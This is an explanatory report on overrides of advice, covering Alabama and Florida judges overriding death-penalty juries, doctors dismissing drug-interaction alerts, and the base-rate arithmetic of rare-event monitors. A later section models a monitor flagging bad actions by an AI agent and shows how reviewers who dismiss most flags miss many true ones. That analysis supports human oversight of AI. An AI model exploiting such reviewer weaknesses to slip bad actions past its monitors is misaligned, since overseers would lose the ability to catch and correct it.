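The case for letting judges override juries began as a response to arbitrary jury sentencing. Florida gave judges the final decision after the US Supreme Court struck down existing death penalty laws in 1972, partly because juries had applied them erratically. In *Proffitt v. Florida* (1976), the Court reasoned that judges should be more consistent than jurors because they have more experience of sentencing. In *Harris v. Alabama* (1995), it held that because the Constitution allowed a judge to impose a death sentence alone, a state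 could also have the judge consider a jury's view and trust the judge to weigh it properly.

Most of the counts come from *The Death Penalty in Alabama* (2011) by the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal nonprofit that campaigns against override. Its interpretations need some caution, but it lists the judge and year for every Alabama override, so readers can check some of its claims.

| | Alabama | Florida | Delaware |
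|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge had to do with the jury's recommendation | "Consider" it | Give it "great weight" | Give it "great weight" |
| Test for imposing death after a vote for life | No strict test | The *Tedder* test | Nearly the same as Florida's |
| How trial judges were chosen | Partisan elections | Elections without party labels | Appointment |
| Overrides from life to death | 98 by 2011 | None after 1999 | One, which a higher court reversed |
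| Overrides from death to life | 9 by 2011 | 87 from 1992 to early 2011 | Most of the state's overrides |

Under the *Tedder* test, named after a 1975 Florida case, a judge could impose death against the jury's recommendation only if the facts were so clear that "virtually no reasonable person could differ". The judge had to find the jury unreasonable, which is much harder than finding it wrong.

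The table's time periods don't match. Alabama's nine overrides to life go back to 1978. The Equal Justice Initiative lists only three since 1992, while Florida had 87 over nearly the same years. Florida also sentences more people to death, but its death row in 2011 was only about twice the size of Alabama's, which is far too small a difference to explain the gap.

### What was Alabama's override rate?

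The Equal Justice Initiative does not give the number of times juries recommended life or death, which we would need to calculate the override rate, but its figures let us estimate the number of death recommendations. Houston County's 27 death sentences made up 6 percent of the state's total, so Alabama had imposed roughly 450. Judges imposed 98 of those by override, so about 350 followed the jury's recommendation. Judges also reduced nine death recommendations to life, so juries recommended death about 360 times, and judges overrode between 2 and 3 percent of those recommendations. The estimate is rough because the county's share is rounded and some defendants gave up their right to a sentencing jury.

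The rate at which Alabama's judges overrode life recommendations is still unknown. It would be 20 percent if they accepted four for every one they overrode, and 50 percent if they accepted as many as they overrode. In either case, they would have overruled the more lenient verdict far more often than the harsher one, as South Korea's judges did.

### Did a stricter standard stop overrides?

The *Tedder* test was already in force when Florida judges often overrode juries to impose death, so it may be less effective than Florida's record since 1992 suggests. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Woodward v. Alabama* (2013), counted 89 such overrides in Florida and 30 in Alabama in the 1980s. In the 1990s, there were 26 in Florida and 44 in Alabama.

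So a demanding standard was not enough by itself. Enforcement may explain the later decline, since judges have little reason to override a jury if they expect an appeals court to reverse them. Delaware shows how this could work. Only one judge there imposed death against a jury's recommendation, and the state's supreme court overturned the sentence twice before the judge imposed life in 2004.

In the early 2000s, Alabama's supreme court tightened the state's standard, ruling that judges must treat a jury's vote for life as a reason against a death sentence and must explain convincingly why they were setting it aside. Judges continued to override unanimous votes for life, including one in 2011, which suggests that the rule was weakly enforced. The Equal Justice Initiative argues that appeals courts failed to enforce it, because in 57 of the 98 overrides on its list the judge had not treated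 the jury's vote that way. That is weaker evidence, because only 21 of the 98 overrides date from 2002 or later, so at least 36 of those 57 came before the rule.

### Elections, voting rules and individual judges

Alabama's trial judges faced partisan elections every six years, while Delaware's were appointed. Candidates in Alabama advertised their support for the death penalty. Judge Ferrill McRae ran a television advertisement showing the names of murderers he had sentenced to death, including George Martin, whose jury had voted for life.

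It is much harder to show that elections caused particular overrides. The Equal Justice Initiative points out that overrides made up 30 percent of new death sentences in 2008, an election year, and 7 percent in 1997, a non-election year. There were three overrides in 2008 and one in 1997. In 1991, also not a regular election year, half of the state's new death sentences came from overrides.

The full list gives only modest support to the election theory. Alabama holds its regular elections in even-numbered years, and 55 of the 98 overrides that imposed a death sentence came in those years, compared with 43 in odd-numbered years. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The test is crude because most judges are not on the ballot in any given election year, and a judge worried about voters may avoid appearing lenient throughout a six-year term.

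A second explanation for the direction of overrides is the number of votes a jury needed. An Alabama jury could recommend life with seven votes out of 12 but needed ten to recommend death. Florida juries could recommend death by a bare majority, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sentencing Practices and the Death Penalty* (2026). Judges who were more willing to overrule a divided jury would have seen many close votes for death in Florida and none in Alabama, so they might have overridden in different directions in the two states even without any political motive.

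But close votes can't explain all of Alabama's overrides. Judges there imposed death in 14 cases where the jury had voted unanimously for life, and in 12 where the vote was nine to three. The Equal Justice Initiative takes this as a sign of irrationality, since a unanimous jury deserves more weight. As with the Korean juries, though, the comparison depends on how often each kind of vote occurred. If unanimous votes were much more common, judges may have overridden a smaller share of them.

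The choice of judge clearly mattered in some cases. McRae overrode six votes for life and never overrode a vote for death. Two other judges each overrode five votes for life, so three judges accounted for 16 of the 98 cases. Another judge, Dale Segrest, who was facing re-election, told the court that without the latest death sentence the judge's record would have been "three black people to death and no white people". That reason had nothing to do with what the jury had heard. A duty to give reasons, which could also apply to people reviewing AI flags, may expose a bad override without preventing it.

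### Were the overrides justified?

A judge's choice between a life sentence and death is partly a moral one, so later evidence can't always show which sentence was right, but it can sometimes show that the defendant was innocent. A jury wrongly convicted Walter McMillian of murder and voted for a life sentence. The judge, who also wrongly believed he was guilty, overruled the jury and sentenced him to death. McMillian spent six years on death row before his lawyers proved that prosecution witnesses had lied.

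Three of Alabama's six death row exonerations involved override, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Overrides produced only about a fifth of the state's death sentences. Jurors with some remaining doubt about guilt may be more likely to vote for life, which would make overriding them especially dangerous. But with only six exonerations, chance could also explain the pattern.

The Equal Justice Initiative also notes that 37 percent of the people sentenced by override had left death row after courts reversed their convictions or sentences. That is a serious rate of error, but we can't tell whether judges did worse than juries without the reversal rate for death sentences that juries had recommended.

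### The end of override

In January 2016 the US Supreme Court struck down Florida's system in *Hurst v. Florida*. It held that a jury, not a judge, must find the facts that make a death sentence possible, and that an advisory recommendation was not enough. Delaware's supreme court struck down the state's death penalty law that August. Alabama abolished override by statute on April 11, 2017. By then its judges had overridden juries 112 times, 91 percent of the time to impose a death sentence, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's updated count.

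Delaware's ruling applied to everyone already on its death row, but Alabama's law did not apply to earlier sentences, which left 33 people on Alabama's death row whose juries had voted for life. They made up more than a fifth of the people there. One of them was Kenneth Smith, whose jury had voted 11 to 1 for life. Alabama executed him in January 2024. Later that year, state lawmakers rejected a bill to resentence the others, and another attempt failed in 2026.

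As of July 2026, 25 people in Alabama still faced execution after a judge overrode their jury's vote for life, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *Despite Jury Verdicts for Life, People in Alabama Still Face Execution* (2026). Four of those juries had voted unanimously for life. Since 1976, the state has executed 12 people whose juries voted for life. Roy Moore, a former chief justice of Alabama who supports the death penalty, has called for the abolition of judicial override to cover the remaining prisoners.

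### Advisory juries in federal civil trials

American federal judges can also use advisory juries in civil cases where the parties have no right to a binding jury, such as many that seek a court order. Rule 39(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets judges do this at a party's request or on their own initiative. There seems to be no published national count of how often judges use these juries or reject their findings.

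The rules give federal judges less incentive to agree with an advisory jury than Korean judges have. A Korean judge must give reasons for departing from the jury, which makes agreeing easier. Under Rule 52, a federal judge who uses an advisory jury must set out findings of fact and legal conclusions whether or not they match the jury's, so agreeing saves less work.

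## How often do doctors dismiss automated medication alerts, and are they right to?

Doctors override between 80 and 90 percent of drug interaction alerts, according to two pooled estimates. They are often right to, because many alerts don't matter for the particular patient. But doctors can be right about nearly every alert they dismiss and still miss many of the important ones. In a Seoul emergency department, 96 percent of overrides were justified, yet doctors dismissed 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered.

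### How an alert reaches the doctor

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software compares it with the patient's record and a database of known risks. It checks for problems such as an allergy to the drug, a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys, or an interaction with another prescription. Most of these checks are fixed rules that take little account of the individual patient.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes how the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium sort drug interactions into three groups. For the least serious, a bar on the screen shows information that the doctor can ignore. A "severe" interaction opens a pop-up, but the doctor can continue without giving a reason. To override an alert for a "very severe" interaction, the doctor must type a reason and confirm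 it with a password.

The Leuven software checks each prescription for interactions with drugs from the seven days before and after it, even if the patient never takes them at the same time. A doctor who stops one blood thinner and starts another therefore gets a warning about combining them. Such warnings made up half of the 38,409 very severe alerts from 2019 to 2021. Doctors overrode 92 percent of them, mostly explaining that the patient would not be on both drugs. Hospital pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of these explanations and found 88 cases, about 1 percent, in which the two prescriptions overlapped. The doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88.

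Doctors overrode 88 percent of very severe alerts overall, and pharmacists saw a reason to intervene in only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed.

The override rate also depends on how easily doctors can dismiss an alert. In one hospital's system, mandatory alerts stopped 97 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54 percent and reminders 1 percent, according to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. The three levels covered different problems, so we can't attribute the whole gap to how hard each alert was to dismiss.

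Researchers also have to decide what counts as an override. With a pop-up, they can count how often doctors clicked past it. Some systems instead show a line of text beside the order and require no response, so researchers check whether the order changed. A doctor may cancel the order and enter the same one again an hour later, which a simple log would record as an accepted alert.

### Override rates across hospitals

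*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90 percent of drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives a lower pooled estimate of 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 percent. Doctors would be accepting about twice as many alerts under the lower estimate. Neither average is a good prediction for any particular hospital, because virtually all of the variation between studies in the 2024 analysis reflected real differences between them instead of chance.

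Other kinds of alert vary just as much. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46 to 96 percent. Reviewers judged between 29 and 100 percent of the overrides in each study to be justified, and the range was wider for single types of alert.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged justified |
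|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Some of this spread comes from the reviewers, because each study used its own criteria for a justified override, usually based on medical guidelines. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but they were applying the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that reviewers at another hospital would have reached the same verdicts.

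The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are also hard to judge. The most common are that they will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. A plan to monitor justifies an override only if someone carries it out. In Leuven, pharmacists reviewed 3,959 overrides of alerts about pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. They intervened in 146 cases, either because the patient's heart tracing was already abnormal or because nobody had recorded one while the patient was on both drugs.

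A lower override rate does not always mean better judgment. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors there overrode only 60 percent of alerts, but reviewers judged 32 percent of a sample of those overrides unjustified. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the figure for all doctors may be lower. Still, we expect the proportion of overrides that are unjustified to rise somewhat after a hospital removes its useless alerts, because a larger share of the remaining alerts are worth following.

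Doctors can also be selective about which alerts they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* looked at alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 percent. They overrode 60 percent of the alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before, but only 4 percent for other patients. Past use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for the patient, but the doctors were clearly using patients' histories to decide which alerts to follow.

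### An emergency department in Seoul

Most studies of whether overrides are justified look only at alerts that doctors dismissed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) also examined alerts that doctors seemed to have accepted. It covered 382 alerts from the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital between August 2019 and June 2020. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse used each patient's record to judge whether the alert was relevant and whether the doctor had responded well.

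| | Doctor acted on the alert | Doctor overrode the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 |
| Irrelevant alert | 8 | 340 |

The reviewers could not classify the doctor's response to another six irrelevant alerts.

Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant, a precision of 7.3 percent. A doctor with perfect judgment would have overridden the other 354, or 92.7 percent. The doctors overrode 355, or 92.9 percent, but these included more than half of the relevant alerts. An override rate close to the ideal therefore doesn't show that doctors dismissed the right alerts.

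The share of justified overrides is just as misleading. Doctors were justified in 340 of the 355 overrides, or 96 percent, but so many alerts were irrelevant that a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 93 percent of the time.

The doctors acted on 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, compared with about two if they had overridden 355 alerts at random. They acted on only 2 percent of the alerts that the reviewers classified as irrelevant. So they could often tell which alerts mattered, but not often enough for the system to be a dependable safeguard.

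The hospital's logs missed many overrides. Park and colleagues chose 200 alerts that the logs recorded as overridden and 182 that they recorded as accepted. They then counted an alert as overridden if the doctor had ordered the same prescription for the same patient again within 48 hours. This raised the number of overrides from 200 to 355, so doctors had reversed at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances.

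According to the logs, doctors overrode half of the relevant alerts and slightly more than half of the irrelevant ones, as if they couldn't tell the two apart. But the patient records suggest that they usually restored an order after an irrelevant alert and almost never did so after a relevant one. An earlier study of the same hospital used logs and found an override rate of 61.9 percent. The newer study's definition of an override explains some of the difference, but the hospital had also changed its alert database, and the newer study deliberately chose alerts that doctors often overrode.

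The choice of alerts limits how far the Seoul figures apply elsewhere. Park and colleagues studied alerts for 20 frequently overridden drugs, out of 728 that had triggered warnings, and excluded drug interactions. Precision across all the hospital's alerts may well have been higher than 7.3 percent. The alerts also appeared as text that required no response, so doctors may have dismissed some without reading them.

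The reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well. With only 28 relevant alerts, changing a few verdicts would noticeably alter the result. Even if every verdict was correct, the true share of relevant alerts overridden could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 70 percent in a sample this small. The researchers didn't check whether the 15 dismissed alerts led to any harm.

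### Harm after an unjustified override

A study of six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which HealthLeaders covered, followed patients after staff overrode medication alerts. Staff overrode 88.5 percent of about 24,000 alerts between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of these overrides and judged 82 percent justified. Other reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, looked for harm among the patients who had received the flagged drug.

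The researchers found 16.5 adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) per 100 unjustified overrides and 2.7 per 100 justified ones. After they adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an adverse event were 6.14 times as high after an unjustified override as after a justified one (95 percent confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

This is good evidence that the pharmacists could identify the riskier overrides, but weaker evidence that following the alerts would have prevented the harm. Of the 56 adverse events, 52 were only possibly due to the drug, and 36 were a lengthened QT interval, an abnormal reading on a heart tracing that can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. When the pharmacists judged each override, they had considered the patient's QT interval from before treatment. Patients whose interval was already long may therefore have been more likely both to have their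 override judged unjustified and to reach the abnormal range, whatever the new drug did.

One such patient arrived with a very long QT interval. A prescriber overrode an alert about giving trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, with the HIV drug ritonavir. The patient, who was also receiving an antipsychotic, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers thought the override had possibly contributed.

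The two rates imply that about three quarters of the 56 events followed justified overrides, because justified overrides were much more common among patients who received the drug. So even if staff had avoided every unjustified override, most of the events the reviewers found could still have happened.

An earlier study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care found fewer adverse drug events, seven in all, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017). They were also more likely after a mistaken override.

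### Do the alerts help patients?

Trials have found little evidence that drug interaction alerts prevent harm to patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients, seven of them randomized trials. The alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed, but no clear effect on the number of adverse interactions. The estimated odds of an adverse interaction were 14 percent lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44 percent lower to 34 percent higher, so a useful benefit is still possible. Deaths were too rare to show whether alerts made any difference.

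Similarly, a large Australian study found that drug interaction alerts made no significant difference to patient harm or to the number of clinically relevant interactions. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues compared two hospitals that introduced electronic records with interaction alerts with three that introduced the records without alerts. Pharmacists examined more than 2,000 patients' charts from six months before and six months after the change.

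The study also found that only 200 of the 37,229 potential interactions in the charts caused harm, or about one in 186. If a hospital showed an alert for every potential interaction, doctors would have to consider hundreds of alerts to prevent a few injuries, even if they judged each one perfectly.

Doctors can also follow the wrong alerts. *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm* (Young, Baysari and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,144 patients taking opioids in five Australian hospitals. Alerts cut the odds that a patient had any potential opioid interaction by 45 percent, but had no significant effect on the odds of an interaction that pharmacists considered clinically relevant. Doctors seem to have changed prescriptions mainly where the change mattered least, so a lower override rate would not have been a sign of safer care. The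 two Australian studies share authors and a design, and probably hospitals, so neither independently confirms the other.

Software that advises doctors on a wider range of decisions does slightly better. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials and found that such systems raised the share of patients receiving recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In a typical trial, that would mean an increase from about 39 to 45 percent. Patients' health improved much less, by a median of 0.3 percentage points among the 30 trials that reported suitable measures, such as whether patients reached a blood pressure target.

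Some systems do much better than the average, and a quarter of the trials reported gains of at least 10 points in recommended care. More selective alerts may help. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that, in a trial in nine intensive care units, limiting alerts to high-risk drug pairs reduced how often patients received those pairs by 12 percent.

Hospitals can be reluctant to go without alerts, whatever the evidence. Melissa Baysari, who led the five-hospital study, told Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that her team had "a lot of trouble" finding hospitals willing to leave them off. Staff assumed the alerts protected patients. She also argued that adding alerts shifts responsibility from the hospital to the doctor, who takes the blame for missing an important one.

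### Two explanations for alert fatigue

Doctors could miss relevant alerts because they receive too many at once or because they have seen the same ones too often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They call the first *cognitive overload*, in which a doctor has too much information and too little time or attention to find the useful part. The second is *desensitization*, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been exposed to it. A hospital should show fewer useless alerts if overload is the main problem, but if it is desensitization, the hospital could retire old alerts or change how they look.

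The study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centers in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013. They received about 326,000 alerts on drug interactions and allergies and 1.27 million reminders about other care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

The overload explanation fit the reminder data fairly well. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If a clinician accepted 20 percent of reminders, we would expect a similar colleague who received one more per visit to accept 14 percent. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so a busy schedule alone does not seem to cause overrides.

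The overload explanation fits less well with the finding that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, since extra drug alerts should also add to overload. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as having patients who take many medicines, may be responsible. A similar factor could also have affected the main result, because the study compared different clinicians and did not experimentally vary the number of reminders.

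Repeated alerts are also an imperfect test of overload. The researchers used them as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not check more than a million alerts by hand. But a doctor who has considered a drug interaction and accepted the risk may be reasonable to dismiss the same warning at the next visit. When clinicians overrode the first drug alert in a series of repeats, they overrode the later ones 99.9 percent of the time, which could reflect habit or a consistent decision. Baysari favors habit as an explanation for many overrides, but describes this as a theory.

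The drug alerts were little help in studying fatigue, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them and that rate had almost no room to fall. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, perhaps because they had less training in pharmacology.

Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each. If clinicians were becoming desensitized, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 showed that pattern, probably because many patients have already had the vaccine by late in the season. Doctors' acceptance of the painkiller alerts described earlier was also stable, at between 60 and 66 percent every year from 2020 to 2024.

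Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, though. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become less responsive to alerts in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. The evidence for overload is stronger, but both could occur in the same hospital.

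### Why an override rate does not measure fatigue

An override rate depends on how good the alerts are as well as on how much attention doctors pay to them. The Seoul doctors would have had a high override rate even if they had considered every alert carefully. Doctors who override most alerts may also still find them useful. In Leuven, doctors overrode 88 percent of the most serious warnings, yet 88 percent of those who answered a survey called the system at least moderately useful. Only about one in ten doctors responded, however, and those who disliked the system may have been less likely to respond.

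Researchers rarely measure alert fatigue directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 earlier reviews in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026). Only one defined fatigue in a way that could be used to decide whether it was present, and that definition used only the number of alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were justified.

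Ray and colleagues suggest comparing how often doctors dismiss different kinds of alert. Similar rates would make fatigue a more likely explanation, because they would suggest that doctors weren't paying attention to the content. In the Boston intensive care units, the rates differed widely. Staff overrode 97 percent of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 88 percent of the overrides they examined justified. Staff overrode only 2 percent of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers judged just three of the 21 overrides they examined justified. Staff evidently noticed which kind of alert they were seeing, although they could still have grown careless about the kidney alerts.

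Ray and colleagues propose, as a better measure, a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. Where most alerts are irrelevant, as in Seoul, hospitals should track responses to relevant and irrelevant alerts separately. If the Seoul doctors had started dismissing every relevant alert, their overall rate of appropriate responses would have fallen only from 92 to 89 percent.

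The measure would take more work than counting clicks, because someone would have to judge whether each alert in a sample was relevant, and the Seoul reviewers often disagreed about that. It also would not detect fatigue that had set in before the baseline. This could have happened in the study by Ancker and colleagues, which began in 2010 at health centers that had used the same electronic record system since 2003.

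## Why are committees usually followed and automated alerts usually dismissed?

Committees and juries decide questions where yes and no are both common answers, whereas automated alerts look for rare problems. Because the problems are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false flags, and a perfect reviewer would dismiss most of its flags. This explains much of the gap in override rates, but it also matters how hard the advice is to overrule. In one hospital trial, clinicians abandoned 57 percent of risky orders when they received a warning that was hard to dismiss, compared with 14 percent without it.

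### How rare problems produce false flags

Precision depends on three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all items that are real problems. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of real problems that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate, *f*, is another name for the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags. True flags make up *b* × *d* of all items and false flags make up (1 − *b*) × *f*, so:

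precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 actions by an AI agent, of which 100 are bad. It flags 90 percent of the bad actions and 1 percent of the good ones. This produces 90 true flags and 999 false ones, a precision of 8.3 percent. A reviewer who judged every flag correctly would dismiss 92 percent of them.

Catching all 100 bad actions would raise the monitor's precision to only 9.1 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 47 percent. If bad actions were ten times rarer, precision with the same monitor would fall below 1 percent.

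People who screen for other rare events have the same problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of mammograms that detect 80 percent of breast cancers and clear 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women have cancer, only about 7 percent of those who test positive do. In computer security, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that systems for detecting intruders need a very low false alarm rate to be useful. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that the field still has no clear idea how low the rate must be.

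An expert committee would look far more reliable than an equally accurate monitor if the monitor were looking for something rare. Suppose two thirds of new drugs deserve approval, and a committee judges 90 percent of the good drugs and 90 percent of the bad ones correctly. A regulator who always knew the right answer would overrule 10 percent of its votes. Now suppose a monitor with the same error rates checks 100,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. It would raise 90 true flags and 9,990 false ones, so a reviewer who always knew the right answer would dismiss 99 percent of its flags.

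Part of the contrast arises because researchers count both a committee's yes and no votes as advice, but count only a monitor's flags. If we also counted each case the first monitor didn't flag as a recommendation to do nothing, a perfect reviewer would overrule just 1 percent of its advice. South Korean judges may show a milder form of this effect. They overruled about a quarter of acquittals, the less common verdict, but fewer than 2 percent of convictions.

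Low precision may also explain why some judges pay little attention to software. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to scores that label defendants as high risk for violence. It cites a study by Stevenson in which introducing one such score, the PSA, had little effect on how many defendants judges detained. Judges may have recognized that the label carried little information, but they might have ignored a more informative score too.

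### What happens to the true flags

Real reviewers dismiss some true flags and act on some false ones. The doctors in the Seoul emergency department acted on 46 percent of true alerts and 2 percent of false ones. In the example with 100 bad actions, the monitor flags 90 of them, and a reviewer with the same rates as the doctors would catch only 41. The table compares this reviewer with three others who receive the same 1,089 flags.

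| Reviewer | Flags dismissed | Bad actions caught | Good actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every flag correctly | 92% | 90 | 0 |
| Performs like the Seoul doctors | 94% | 41 | 20 |
| Acts on 8.3% of flags at random | 92% | 7 | 83 |
| Dismisses every flag unread | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A system's overall detection rate is the monitor's rate multiplied by the reviewer's, so a careless reviewer can lower it as much as a poor monitor. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the US food assistance program, with AI flagging payment errors and staff correcting them. When the AI's detection rate fell from 80 to 60 percent, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target. The same number met it when the rate at which staff corrected true flags fell by the same amount. In a version that added ordinary reviews, 25 jurisdictions met the target after the fall in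 detection and 24 after the fall in correction. The fall in correction did slightly more harm because staff could still catch an unflagged error in an ordinary review, but a flagged case was not reviewed again.

Reviewers may also become worse at recognizing real problems when they see few of them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 percent of the cases they read during that period had cancer, and they missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12 percent of the same cancers.

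The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference. But we would expect them to try harder with patients who seemed real, so motivation can't easily explain the higher miss rate in normal work.

Adding reviewers doesn't always solve this. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells in images. When 10 percent of the images showed one, close to the 8.3 percent of flags that were true in the example, students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. Majority votes among seven students appeared to miss even more, because each student was more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell.

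Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Too Much of the Same*. They asked 226 people to sort images of galaxies that an AI model had passed on to humans. When most of the images were of one type, participants became less accurate on that common type, not on the rare one. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. A reviewer who reacted this way to mostly false flags would act on too many of them. The mammogram study is better evidence about professional reviewers because it measured experts in their normal work, though they weren't checking flags from a monitor.

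### When is a flag worth acting on?

A reviewer also has to weigh the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is true, C_f the cost of acting on a false flag, and C_m the cost of dismissing a true one. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × C_f on average, because the action is needless only if the flag is false. Dismissing costs *p* × C_m on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when *p* × C_m is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_f, which rearranges to:

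*p* > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless action, a reviewer should act on a flag when its chance of being correct is above 1/21, or 4.8 percent. If 8.3 percent of flags are correct, a reviewer with no further information should act on all of them. If a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/6, or 16.7 percent, and the same reviewer should act on none. The best override rate changes from zero to 100 percent when a miss becomes less than about 11 times as bad as a needless action.

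Reviewers can usually find out more before they decide. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors two thresholds for the probability of a disease. They should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and order a test in between.

The same reasoning applies to flags. Suppose the loss is 1 for a needless action, 5 for a miss, and 0.1 for an investigation that always reveals the truth. If *p* is the probability that a flag is true, investigating it is better than dismissing it when 5*p* is more than 0.1, and better than acting on it immediately when 1 − *p* is more than 0.1. The reviewer should therefore investigate any flag with a 2 to 90 percent chance of being true. Flags with a precision of 8.3 percent are worth investigating, though not worth acting on unchecked. Dismissing them all would make sense only if the loss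 from an investigation were more than about 0.4.

A monitor's designers face a related choice when they decide how suspicious an item must be before the monitor flags it. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) points out that the best setting depends on how users weigh misses against false alarms. Designers have had little to go on except the assumption that users mind both equally.

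People don't naturally follow the cost rule. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 138 students worked on a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true, depending on the condition. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when half the alarms were true, they answered about half. If they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, they should have answered all or none, depending on the costs. The random reviewer in the table above uses the same matching strategy, so a reviewer can reach a perfect override rate by learning how often the monitor is right, without knowing which flags are right.

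### Why comparing the three settings isn't enough

Precision is not the only difference between alerts and committees.

| | FDA and its committees | Judges and advisory juries | Doctors and medication alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 12–22% | 7–9% in South Korea | 80–90% for drug interactions |
| Volume of advice | Seven votes in 2025 | One verdict per trial | Often about 1,000 drug alerts per clinician a year |
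| What the decider knows | The same trial results, plus staff reviews | The same evidence in court | More about the patient than the software does |
| What overruling takes | Departing from a public vote | Written reasons in South Korea | Often one click |

We would expect almost every difference in the table to make overrides of alerts more common, so comparing committees with alerts can't show which difference matters most. Studies that change one feature within a single setting are more useful.

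### Too many alerts, or too little time

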